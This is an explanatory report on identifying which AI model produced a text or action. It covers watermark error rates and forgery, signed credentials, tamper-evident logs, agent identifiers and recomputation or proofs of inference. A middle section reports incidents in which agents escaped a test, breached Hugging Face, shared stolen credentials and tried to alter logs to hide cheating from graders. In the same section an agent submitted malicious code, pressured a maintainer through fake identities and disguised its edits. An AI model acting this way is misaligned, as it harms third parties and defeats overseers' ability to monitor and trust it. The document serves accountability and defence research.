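No formula gives the false positive rate of SynthID-Text's more elaborate detector, so its operator has to set the threshold using samples of unmarked text. When Dao and colleagues set the threshold on general web pages, the detector worked well on other pages from the same collection. On Python code, its false positive rate exceeded 1.5% with every one of the 1,000 keys, and with the average key it flagged more than a third of unmarked programs. Even if it caught every marked program, a positive result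 on code would then have a likelihood ratio of less than 3.

Google and Anthropic haven't published the details of their detectors, so their actual error rates may be lower. Dao and colleagues only suspect that Google uses the elaborate version. An expert who testified to a 1% false positive rate would still need to show that someone had measured it with the provider's actual key on similar writing.

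For schemes with a valid average rate, Dao and colleagues recommend a much stricter threshold. If the false positive rate averaged over keys is 0.0025%, at most 0.5% of keys can have a rate above 0.5%. The chance of either drawing one of those keys or getting a false alarm from another key is therefore at most 1%. In the green-list example, this raises the required $z$ from 2.33 to about 4.06, or 129 green tokens out of 200. The original text, with 130, would just meet this threshold. On long passages, the stricter threshold reduced detection of the green-list watermark only from 99.8% to 99.3%, but the drop was larger on short passages. This approach does not work for SynthID-Text's elaborate detector, which has no valid average rate.

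### What a detected watermark identifies

Anthropic describes a positive result as evidence that Claude was likely involved with the text at some point, not proof that Claude was its sole or original author. If Claude translates a person's essay, it chooses every word of the translation, so the translation carries the watermark even though the ideas are the person's. If Claude only corrects the essay's punctuation, it may make too few choices for the watermark to be detectable. Someone may also have added to or cut the text after Claude worked on it. Mistral's detector does not separate marked passages from unmarked ones, so a few generated paragraphs can cause it to flag a whole document.

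Anthropic says the watermark also contains nothing from which anyone could identify the user or their organisation, or recover their chats. OpenAI's detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark. Outsiders can't verify such assurances. Nemecek and colleagues point out that a provider could give each customer a different key, then identify who requested a text by checking which key matches. The published SynthID-Text method carries no message, but other methods can encode one, such as an account number or a model version.

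A provider could also give each model version its own key, so that a detector could identify the version, which most of the methods in earlier sections cannot do reliably. There is no public evidence that any provider does this, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral do not describe a detector that reports the version. Separate keys would also require a stricter detection threshold, because a provider that checked an unmarked text against 20 keys, each with an independent 1% false positive rate, would get at least one false match about 18% of the time.

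A Claude watermark leaves 19 candidate models. It can't show whether Fable answered a customer's request or an Opus model took over after a safety filter intervened, because both carry the watermark. It also doesn't identify the company that ran the model, which could be Anthropic or one of its cloud partners.

Some watermarks do not even identify the model's developer. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, published on 2 December 2026, explains that the company marks the output of all the models it hosts in Vibe, including other developers' models. A Mistral watermark can therefore appear on text that no Mistral model wrote. Conversely, text from a Mistral model may not match Mistral's standard key, because customers who run the company's software on their own machines set their own secret keys. Hugging Face's *Introducing SynthID Text* explains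 that Google DeepMind's code for SynthID-Text is also available for other models, so identifying a text's source depends on whose key matches rather than which watermarking scheme was used.

Distillation can weaken even that link, because a model trained on watermarked text can pick up the watermark. Sander and colleagues designed TextSeal partly to protect against distillation in this way. But a match may then point to the teacher model when the student wrote the text, much as ATLAS attributed a Qwen student's prose to Claude.

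Open models are harder to watermark because whoever runs the model also controls the software that picks the tokens. GaussMark, one of the schemes Dao and colleagues tested, instead adds a secret pattern of small random changes to the weights. The user can't simply switch this watermark off, but the detector needs the model's original weights.

### Who can check a result

Access to detectors is limited because they can also help people remove or forge watermarks, so most people can't check a text. OpenAI also cites the risk of errors as a reason for keeping its detector off the public web. *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* (Byrne, 2026) reports that Aaronson was "gratified" by the EU's marking law but "disappointed" that the public still lacks effective detection tools.

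It also creates a problem of independence, because only the provider that holds the key can run the test and nobody else can confirm the result, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*. If a customer says that Claude wrote a harmful passage and Anthropic denies it, Anthropic is both a party to the dispute and the operator of the main test. A writer who is wrongly flagged can't get the result checked independently either. Nemecek and colleagues recommend independent audits, published error rates and a dispute process that doesn't depend on the provider alone. They also want detectors to report a score instead of a yes or no.

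There is no shared detector, so an investigator who doesn't know the provider has to submit the text to several. Each additional test raises the chance of a false match, as with the version keys.

Some researchers are trying to let outsiders run or check detection without giving them the whole key. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (2026) proposes splitting the signal between two keys. The provider publishes a detector that uses one key, so that other platforms can run it, and keeps the second key private. The paper concludes that this creates a real but limited risk. PVMark keeps the key secret but lets the provider prove mathematically that it ran the detector correctly. This proof would help a court that doubted the provider's honesty, but it would not show that the detector's error rate was low.

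### Signatures as a defence against forgery

Researchers have removed and forged existing text watermarks in experiments. As with imitated writing styles, forgery is the greater danger, because it creates false evidence. The usual guarantee against false positives assumes that the writer knew nothing about the key and had never seen marked text, so it doesn't cover forgery.

One defence is to make the pattern harder to learn without making it easier to erase. KeyedLex, designed by Carmona and colleagues, chooses its green list according to the grammar of the previous sentence, because a paraphrase changes a sentence's words more often than its grammar. Its detector tries every list, so it can still recognise a marked sentence after someone has rewritten the one before. KeyedLex does not rule out forgery, but it resisted attackers who knew each design but not its key better than the alternatives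 did. It lost about half of its signal on the measure where it was weaker, while the best alternative lost two-thirds.

Digital signatures offer a stronger guarantee. The provider signs a message with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but can't create a new one. An ordinary signature stops working if a single character changes, so it doesn't suit text that people edit. *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) introduces signatures that still work on text close to what the provider signed. These signatures use a special kind of hash, a short code that lets software check whether two texts are similar. The software hides the signature in the model's choice of words.

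Let $\zeta$ be the text under examination, and let $\Phi(\zeta, y) = 1$ mean that $\zeta$ is close to part of a response $y$. The scheme guarantees, except with negligible probability, that

$$\text{Verify}(\zeta) = 1 \iff \Phi(\zeta, y) = 1 \text{ for some response } y \text{ that the attacker obtained}.$$

This means, from left to right, that nobody can make an unrelated text pass as the model's and, from right to left, that light editing can't remove the watermark. Both hold against any attacker with realistic computing power who doesn't have the private key, even one who has seen many marked texts and can run the public test.

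The guarantee depends on what counts as close. Replacing "acquitted" with "convicted" changes only one word, so the edited text would still pass even though the sentence's meaning is reversed. Lin and colleagues address this with a version that also recovers the original passage, so that a reader can see what the model wrote and judge whether the provider should be held responsible for the edited text. Similarly, the test in *DHMark* (2026), another design with public verification, shows that a text contains a watermark the issuer authorised, but not that the whole document is unaltered.

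Signatures also need more text than statistical watermarks, which can sometimes be detected in 200 tokens. A common type of digital signature is 512 bits long, and a choice between two equally likely words can hide at most one bit. Carrying the signature would therefore take at least 512 such choices, plus more for the redundancy that lets it survive editing. Lin and colleagues prove their guarantee only for substitutions, not insertions or deletions, and a full paraphrase would remove the watermark. A signature identifies a key, so it would identify a model version only if the provider gave each version its own key.

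### Marking laws

Many providers began watermarking text in 2026, mainly because of the EU's AI Act. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as AI-generated, though the mark need not name the model. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

The European Commission's Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out one way to comply. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026), the Code is voluntary, but following it creates a presumption of compliance. About 190 organisations had signed by August, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Code sets a threshold of 200 tokens for text. At that length, OpenAI's detector missed about one passage in five, even on a favourable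 subject.

The Code has separate sections for providers and deployers. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* notes that a provider's watermark does not meet this requirement, because readers can't see it. A publisher that relies on Claude's watermark may therefore still have to add a visible label.

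China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, put more weight on labels that people can see. Services that generate text must add a visible notice, and files must carry metadata that includes the service provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The rules encourage watermarks in the content itself but don't require them. The metadata identifies the provider more directly than the EU requires, but it is lost when someone copies the text out of the file.

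California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, covers images, video and audio, but not text. It requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure, as far as technically feasible, with the provider's name, the AI system's name and version number, the time of creation and a unique identifier. This is the information an investigator would most want. Providers must also offer the public a free detection tool.

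## Signed metadata, stored logs and agent identifiers

Style tests, fingerprints and watermarks all infer a model's identity from its output. A provider can also record which model it used when it generates an output, either in data attached to the output or in its own logs. Such a record can include the exact version, the time and the customer, which tests of a finished text can seldom identify. But an investigator has to establish that the record was accurate when the provider made it, that nobody has changed it since, and that nothing is missing.

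### What a content credential shows

A content credential is a signed statement about a file's origin, stored with the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes the standard for these credentials. Anthropic adds them to images and other supported files that Claude generates, and offers a free tool for checking the credentials.

C2PA's *Content Credentials* describes how software builds a manifest, a bundle of signed metadata about a file. The software writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as how it was made. It then gathers these into a claim and signs the claim with a private key.

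The signature protects the file through cryptographic hashes, short codes that change completely if a single character of the data changes. According to the technical site imgkey, the claim includes a hash of every assertion, and one assertion contains a hash of the file itself. The software leaves the manifest out of the file's hash because adding the manifest to the file would otherwise change that hash.

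To check a credential, software follows the steps that C2PA sets out:

1. Find the current manifest and the claim inside it.
2. Check the claim's signature with the signer's public key.
3. Check the time-stamp, and whether the issuer has revoked the signer's certificate.
4. Recompute the hash of each assertion.
5. Check the manifests of any earlier files that went into this one.
6. Recompute the hash of the file's content.

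If every step succeeds, the holder of the key signed these assertions about exactly this file. The checks can't show that the assertions are true, because a credential would also pass if a company signed a false model name. Trust therefore depends on who signed, and according to imgkey, the specification leaves the choice of acceptable signers to a separate trust list.

A credential identifies the model version only if the signer includes it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice recommends that providers include it where feasible, along with the provider's name, the time and the type of operation, according to the law firm PLMJ in *Code of Conduct on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026).

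Credentials are easy to lose. A screenshot saves only the pixels on the screen, so it doesn't include the manifest. Converting or re-saving a file can also remove it. Copying a paragraph from a PDF leaves the manifest behind because plain text has nowhere to store it. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Code encourages online platforms to preserve metadata when people upload files but doesn't require it.

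If someone edits a file and leaves the old manifest in place, the final check fails and reveals the change. If a file has no manifest, there is no sign of whether it ever had one, so a missing manifest is very weak evidence about where the file came from.

C2PA's partial remedy is a soft binding, which is a watermark or a code computed from how the content looks. According to imgkey, a soft binding survives moderate changes such as compression. Software can use it to find a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere.

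### Searching a provider's stored outputs

A provider can keep a copy or a content fingerprint of every text its models write. Someone with a disputed passage can then ask the provider to search for it.

A hash of the whole output would be a poor fingerprint, because removing one comma changes it. A sturdier method is to store a hash of every sequence of, say, five words. If $S(Q)$ is the set of sequences in the disputed text and $S(R)$ the set in a stored output, the overlap is

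$$C = \frac{|S(Q) \cap S(R)|}{|S(Q)|}.$$

A 200-word passage has 196 five-word sequences. If someone changes a quarter of the words at random, about 24% of the sequences ($0.75^5$), or roughly 47, remain intact. Two unrelated texts seldom share more than a few, apart from quotations and standard phrases, so the match would still be clear. Edits this heavy reduced detection of OpenAI's watermark to 17%. Searching stored logs is more reliable after such edits because a long run of identical words is strong evidence by itself, while each watermarked token adds only a little.

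A full paraphrase leaves few word sequences intact, so the provider has to search by meaning. In a 2023 test by Kalpesh Krishna and colleagues, a search of 15 million stored outputs found 80% to 97% of passages that software had paraphrased, at a false positive rate of 1%. A large provider's archive would be far bigger and contain many similar answers to popular questions, so chance matches would be more common.

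A match also doesn't prove that the model composed the words, because a user can paste in someone else's text and ask the model to repeat it. The investigator should check whether the passage was in the user's prompt, and whether the log entry is older than the first known copy.

A provider that stores outputs builds an archive of its customers' conversations. Storing only fingerprints of the outputs reveals less, but anyone who holds the fingerprints can still test whether a customer received a particular text. Deleting the archive sooner protects privacy but also destroys evidence. If a search finds nothing, the provider may have deleted the entry, the text may have come from a copy of the model running elsewhere, or the provider may be lying. Outsiders can't tell which of these happened, because usually only the provider can run the search.

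The EU's Code treats fingerprinting and logging as additions to other marks. PLMJ reports that the Code describes logging as better suited to text than fingerprinting, but neither is enough on its own to meet the Act's marking duty.

### What a log entry should contain

A log can show which model produced an output only if it contains the right details. The table lists the details an investigator would need for each model call.

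| Detail | Useful form | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | A hash of the weights, or an identifier that never changes its meaning | Which model answered, whatever name the customer requested |
| Settings | Temperature, reasoning level, numerical precision, random seed | Whether a later run used the same configuration |
| System prompt | The full text, or a hash with the text stored separately | Whether hidden instructions affected the behaviour |
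| Time | Start and finish, from a synchronised clock | Whether the call came before the disputed event |
| Request identifier | A unique code that every intermediary passes on | Which entries in other companies' logs concern the same request |
| Parent identifier | The request or agent run that triggered this call | Who or what started the sequence |
| Input and output | Text or hashes, including instructions to tools | Whether this call produced the disputed answer or action |

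A log entry should record the model that ran and, ideally, the requested model name, so that an investigator can see any redirection or fallback to another model.

### Revealing later changes

A provider that controls its own log could rewrite an embarrassing entry. A hash chain makes this detectable. If $e_i$ is the $i$th entry and $H$ is the hash function, the software computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, e_i),$$

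where $\|$ means that the two pieces of data are joined together. Each code depends on the one before it, so changing entry 40 changes the 40th code and every later one.

The chain alone doesn't stop a dishonest provider, who could change entry 40 and then recompute everything after it. To prevent this, the provider has to sign the latest code regularly and send it somewhere outside its control, such as to an auditor or a public ledger. If it does this every hour, it can still alter an entry from 10:30 undetected until it sends the 11:00 code. After that, the recomputed chain will no longer match the code the auditor holds.

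By arranging the hashes in a Merkle tree, the provider could prove to a court or regulator that one customer's entry belongs to the log without showing anyone else's. For a log of about a million entries, the proof needs 20 hashes.

These techniques protect an entry only after it is written. They don't reveal a false model name that the provider recorded or a call that it never logged. Showing that the logged weights ran requires recomputation or a cryptographic proof, and finding missing entries requires records from another party.

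### Where an action loses its history

An agent's action may leave almost no text. Suppose a customer asks a travel company's assistant to cancel a hotel booking. The company's agent software, often called a harness, sends the request to a reseller, which passes it to a provider. The provider's model can't cancel the booking itself, so it replies with an instruction to use the cancellation tool, and the harness sends the command to the hotel's computer. The hotel receives only a booking number and the word "cancel", which is far too little text for stylometry or a watermark to identify the model.

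| Step | What the recipient usually sees | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to travel company | The customer's account | Whether somebody else was using the account |
| Travel company to reseller | The company's access key and the requested model | Which customer and which agent run were involved |
| Reseller to provider | The reseller's access key | The travel company's identity, and the model it originally requested |
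| Model's reply to travel company | A reply labelled with a model name | Which model really answered |
| Travel company to hotel | The company's access key and a command | The model, its version and often the customer |

The reseller is a particular weakness because if it substitutes a cheaper model, even a careful and honest travel company could record the wrong model in its log. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* that such a reseller can also rewrite the messages that pass through it.

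### An intrusion by an unknown model

A victim's logs can show much of what an attacker did without identifying the model behind the attack. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company used an open model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, and within hours it had a timeline and a list of the credentials the attacker had touched. It still didn't know which model the attacker had used, and suggested either a hosted model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open one.

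Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models, which had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, were responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. OpenAI's technical report explains how the two companies connected their evidence. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an outside account, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the same account and the address of an internal OpenAI server.

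These matches are strong evidence that the attack came from OpenAI's systems, because each company collected its data independently. Identifying the models depended much more on OpenAI's own records. According to those records, most of the activity came from an internal research model and some from GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate its key findings. The research model had never been on sale, so no outsider could have collected samples of its writing or queried it through an endpoint.

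Credentials did not reliably show who had acted. The agents used access tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed online, so some of their actions appeared under those users' accounts. Within OpenAI, many test runs shared one credential for the server that supplied software packages. The agents also used that server as a message board to pass stolen credentials to one another. One GPT-5.6 agent took a credential from the board and used it to read ten protected rows of a dataset.

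OpenAI found that its models sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs to hide cheating from automated graders, though none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that graders and monitors received. An agent's own account of its work is therefore unreliable evidence, and the log should be stored where the agent cannot write to it.

### The UK AI Security Institute's July test

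The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, could more easily identify the models responsible when agents misbehaved in its own evaluation that month, because it had chosen the model for each run. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then reviewed the transcripts of 122 runs by seven models, using automated scans and expert reading. They found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, and attributed 17 to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

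The same events would have been much harder to attribute from GitHub, where most of them happened. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and followed them. As a result, accounts did not correspond one-to-one with agents.

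AISI later used the transcripts to investigate why the model attacked. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) summarised the record up to just before the malicious submission, as agent software routinely does during long tasks. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation that did not execute its commands.

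Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Yet with about four additions, when asked directly, it usually said that the attack would be harmful and outside the test's scope. The results make it less plausible that the model attacked only because it lacked evidence that the maintainer was real. But they come from reruns with an altered record, so they can't establish exactly what caused the original decision. The experiment was possible only because AISI had kept the transcript and could still run the same model.

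Anthropic analysed the incident separately in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The transcripts contained sensitive information, so AISI and Anthropic let a few researchers read them in full and gave a larger group redacted copies. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with the evaluation organisation METR for an independent review. This arrangement is a practical way to protect sensitive information without relying only on one company's account.

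These records had a gap. The Record reports that Mythos 5's reasoning was summarised for the log by a smaller model, which at one point appeared to refuse to continue because the reasoning involved social engineering and taking over accounts. The October study used the full reasoning.

Investigators can also miss incidents in a complete log if they search only part of it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests. Anthropic found three incidents but had overlooked a set of transcripts containing a fourth, which involved an early version of Opus 4.6. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

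### Signed handovers and agent identifiers

One way to preserve identity across several companies is to have each one sign what it passes on. Du and colleagues designed TokenProv, a protocol that does this for billing disputes, though the same records could help in an incident.

The user signs an authorisation that lists the permitted providers, identifies each permitted model by a hash of its files, and limits spending and the number of calls. The harness gives each call a new identifier linked to that authorisation. The broker then records the provider, model, endpoint and settings it has chosen, and any change to the messages. At each handover, both sides sign a record containing the same identifiers.

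Because both sides keep a copy of each handover, neither can omit a call without risking detection. Suppose the user authorises two calls to one model, and the broker submits the first receipt twice to hide the second call. Each receipt looks genuine on its own, but the provider, or anyone else with a copy of the second handover, can send that copy to the auditor. The auditor requires exactly one receipt for every call the provider accepted.

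When a check fails, the auditor reports which parties could be at fault, such as "the broker or the provider", instead of guessing at one. In tests by Du and colleagues, the auditor rejected all 1,600 attacks that used valid signatures. The protocol added 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request, which is short compared with the time a model usually takes to answer.

The guarantee covers only the evidence that reaches the auditor, so a call that every party conceals would go undetected. TokenProv also tracks only calls to models, not what the harness does with the replies. In the hotel example, it could establish which model the provider was supposed to run, but the travel company would still need a signed record linking the model's reply to the cancellation.

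An agent identifier would help with that last step. It is a code or cryptographic key that belongs to one agent, or preferably to one run of it, and that the agent presents to each tool it uses. A delegation record adds whose authority the agent is acting on. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a suitable format in 2020 in its token exchange standard, RFC 8693. An access token can name the customer as the subject and the agent as the actor, with any earlier actors nested inside. The hotel would then see that the travel company's agent had cancelled the booking on behalf of a particular customer. The standard has no dedicated field for the model version, so the travel company would have to add one.

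In the July incidents, a separate key for each run would have distinguished the OpenAI agents that shared a credential, provided that one agent could not copy another's key. But no identifier works if an agent can avoid presenting it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's tokens, and Mythos 5 opened ordinary accounts under false names. Tools would have to refuse agents without valid identifiers, but a public site such as GitHub often can't tell an agent from a person. Identifiers are therefore most useful for tracing agents whose operators cooperate.

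### Legal duties to keep logs

The EU's AI Act requires logs only for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those used to screen job applicants. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change these periods.

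None of these duties applies yet. The law firm Cooley reports that amendments postponing them came into force on 27 July 2026. *Article 12*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices.

The three articles do not expressly require recording the model version. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* requires logs to cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after its release and during operation. According to guidance from the aai-institute, the Act doesn't specify what data this means in practice. A provider would struggle to trace a substantial modification without recording versions, so there is a good argument that the duty implies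 recording them, but a log without them wouldn't clearly break the law.

The Act does specify what logs must contain for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition in public places. As datenschutz-notizen explains, they must include the period of use, the reference database, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. This list doesn't include the model version either. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's draft compliance guide, wrongly presents a similar list as the minimum for all high-risk systems.

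Annex IV also requires providers to state the system's version in its technical documentation. A regulator can learn from this which versions existed, but not which one made a particular decision. If a deployer's system runs on another company's model, the system's version number may also stay the same when the model changes.

Six months may also be too short a time to keep logs. The fourth incident that Anthropic found took place in January 2026, but the company didn't discover it until August. If it had kept logs for only six months, it would already have deleted the ones from the incident.

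## Recomputing or proving the model's computation

A valid signature can't show that a log entry names the right model, so checking the entry requires examining the computation itself. A trusted party can run the named model again and compare the results, the provider can supply a mathematical proof that certain weights produced the output, or a chip can report which software and weights it was running. Unlike statistical audits, which test an endpoint as a whole, these methods can test a single output, but usually only if the provider prepared in advance.

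### Running the model again

To repeat a computation, the verifier needs the weights, the full input including any system prompt, the settings and the random seed. If computers did arithmetic exactly, the second run would match the first, and a single different token would show that a different computation had produced the output.

In practice, rounding can make a recomputed result differ from the original. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. Working from the left, it calculates 1,000 + 4 + 4 as 1,000, because 1,004 rounds back to 1,000 each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up. The order of addition varies with the chip, the software and the batch of requests. *DiFR* notes that the problem is worse for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks. In these models, other customers' requests can affect which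 sub-networks handle a token.

*DiFR* proposes two tests that allow for rounding. The first, Token-DiFR, needs only the output tokens. Most serving software picks a token by adding random noise to every candidate's score and taking the highest total. The seed determines the noise, so a verifier with the same seed can recreate it. If candidate $i$ has score $z_i$ and noise $g_i$, the temperature is $T$, and the provider returned token $y$, the verifier calculates

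$$\delta = \max_i\left(z_i + T g_i\right) - \left(z_y + T g_y\right).$$

The gap is zero if the verifier would have picked the same token. Suppose the verifier's totals are 7.31 for "grey", 7.30 for "overcast" and 3.10 for "windy". If the provider returned "overcast", the gap is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If it returned "windy", the gap is 4.21, which suggests different weights, settings or seed. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with honest runs. It can feed the finished answer through the model in one pass, which is often three to five times faster than generating the text again token by token.

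The researchers tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million tokens for each configuration. They measured AUC over thresholds with false positive rates of up to 1%, where a score of 1 means the test separates honest from altered runs perfectly. Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 output tokens. It typically needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect 8-bit storage of the model's working memory of earlier tokens, which is a subtler change.

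Differences between honest setups limit what the test can detect. On the largest model, the verifier could reliably tell a temperature of 1.1 from 1.0 when the hardware and software matched, but not when it allowed for several kinds of hardware. Running that model honestly on different serving software produced gaps about as large as those from the 8-bit memory, so the researchers left that setup out of the main baseline. Someone therefore has to decide which differences to accept as harmless.

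A short answer may not contain enough evidence either. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched between provider and verifier, and often more than 95% matched after a minor change. If those rates were exactly 98% and 95% and the tokens were independent, all 20 tokens of a short reply would match 67% of the time for an honest provider and 36% of the time for the altered model, so a perfect match would be less than twice as likely with the honest provider. If an agent's output is only the command to cancel a booking, several models might produce it under the same seed, and rerunning one of them would not show which model sent it.

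Knowing the seed also makes deliberate evasion harder. A test that measures only how probable the tokens were can miss a quantised model if the provider adjusts the temperature to compensate, but Token-DiFR still detected the model after this adjustment. Token-DiFR requires the provider to let customers set the seed and to reveal how its software turns seeds into noise. At temperature zero there is no noise, so anyone with an open model's weights can already spot-check its hosts. However, a dishonest host could run the real model only for requests at temperature zero.

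### Comparing the model's internal values

The second test, Activation-DiFR, compares activations, the numbers that a model computes internally on the way to each token. There are thousands of them per token, too many to store cheaply. The provider therefore multiplies the list of activations $a$ by a random matrix $P$ that compresses it to a few numbers. The verifier does the same with its own activations $\hat{a}$ and measures the distance

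$$d = \lVert Pa - P\hat{a} \rVert.$$

Random compression roughly preserves distances, so a large $d$ means that the original activations also differed. Activations reveal small changes even when the chosen token is the same. Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit quantisation with an AUC above 0.999 from two output tokens. It doesn't need a shared seed, but the provider has to change its software to save the compressed values when it generates the answer.

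An earlier method, *TOPLOC*, stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens. It reportedly detected every change of model, prompt or precision in its own tests, though *DiFR* found TOPLOC's single fixed threshold unsuited to small deviations such as quantisation. Activation-DiFR needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same detection performance.

Both methods have a loophole. A provider could write any text, run the real model over it and save the resulting activations, which would match even though the model never chose the words. This would not help a provider save money, because it would still have to run the expensive model. But an investigator asking whether a model wrote a threat would need to check how the software chose the tokens, as well as whether the activations match.

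Rerunning a closed model requires weights that its developer won't publish. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to do this without releasing the weights. Devices would record a data centre's network traffic, and the operator would commit to its records before knowing which ones inspectors would choose. The inspectors would then rerun a random sample on computers with no outside connection, for example to check that only approved models were in use.

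### Making every run identical

*EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) removes the rounding differences instead of tolerating them. Each request specifies the software package, driver version, type of graphics processor, settings and seed. The operator runs custom code that always adds numbers in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. Any honest rerun on the same type of processor should then produce the same bytes. Estimates of the slowdown from such code range from about 5% to 20%.

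The operator signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the output, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. For a fixed period, anyone can challenge the result. If someone does, a committee reruns the request inside protected hardware and votes on whether the new output matches the original byte for byte. If at least two-thirds vote that it does, the result stands. Otherwise the operator loses a deposit. The committee reruns only challenged requests, so most requests take little more computation than ordinary inference.

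One honest rerun is enough to expose a false output, but the committee decides the verdict, and the design assumes that members holding at least two-thirds of the deposited money are honest. The members also need the model's weights, so the provider of a closed model would have to rely on the protected hardware to keep them secret. Checking for an exact match has the same weakness on short outputs as Token-DiFR, unless the receipt also covers the model's scores for each token, which the format allows.

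### What a proof of inference establishes

A verifier can check a cryptographic proof without having the weights or the hardware to run them. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes the basic arrangement, in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that this model produced each response. The proof would reveal whether a router had secretly used a cheaper model or an attacker had altered the response on its way to the customer.

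A commitment is a short code computed from the weights. A provider can make one by hashing the weights in blocks, then hashing those hashes together repeatedly until one remains, as in the Merkle trees used for logs. Changing any weight changes the final code, so a provider can't commit to one model and later claim to have committed to another.

Many proofs then rely on the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a huge sum without adding up all its terms. For example, a prover might claim that the values of $g(a,b) = 2a + b + 3ab$ add up to 9 over the four combinations of $a$ and $b$ where each is 0 or 1.

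1. The prover adds up over $b$ only and sends the result, $s(a) = 7a + 1$. The verifier checks that $s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 8 = 9$.
2. The verifier picks a random value for $a$, say 5, for which $s(5) = 36$. The prover sends $g(5,b) = 16b + 10$, and the verifier checks that its values at 0 and 1, which are 10 and 26, add up to 36.
3. The verifier picks a random value for $b$, say 3, which gives 58, and checks that $g(5,3)$ really is 58.

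A prover who falsely claimed a total of 10 would have to send a different line in the first step. Two different lines meet at no more than one point, so a random choice of $a$ almost certainly leaves the prover with another false claim, and the last check fails. With $n$ variables, formulas of degree $d$ and random values drawn from a set of size $|F|$, a false claim passes with probability at most $nd/|F|$. Practical systems use sets so large that this probability is negligible.

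The method suits language models because most of their work is adding up products of weights and activations. The prover starts from the output and works back through the layers, turning each claim into a claim about the layer before. Finally, the verifier checks a combination of the weights at a random point, which the prover computes from the committed weights. The verifier can therefore check a sum of a hundred billion terms without doing a hundred billion additions.

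A zero-knowledge proof adds random masking so the verifier learns only that the statement is true. Closed providers need this property because an ordinary proof reveals a little about the weights.

### How large a model the proofs can cover

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a prover that runs on a single graphics processor. It proved a 4,096-token run of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with about 32 billion parameters, in 92.5 seconds. The proof was 134.8 MiB, cost 6.4 cents to produce at rental prices, and took 19 seconds to check on one processor core. A run of 16,384 tokens took 398 seconds to prove. An older system, zkLLM, took 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens of a 13-billion-parameter model, although it ran on slower hardware and hid the weights.

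The proof covers every generated token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop, so a server can't cut an answer short unnoticed. The customer contributes a random number to the seed so that the server can't choose a convenient seed. The customer must receive the whole input. If the provider adds a hidden system prompt, the proof is for a different input from the one the customer has, and the check fails.

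Sable isn't zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals a few hundred pieces of every block of weights. Solberg calculates that a customer could reconstruct the entire model from about 19,000 proofs, so a provider that used Sable for a closed model would eventually disclose its weights.

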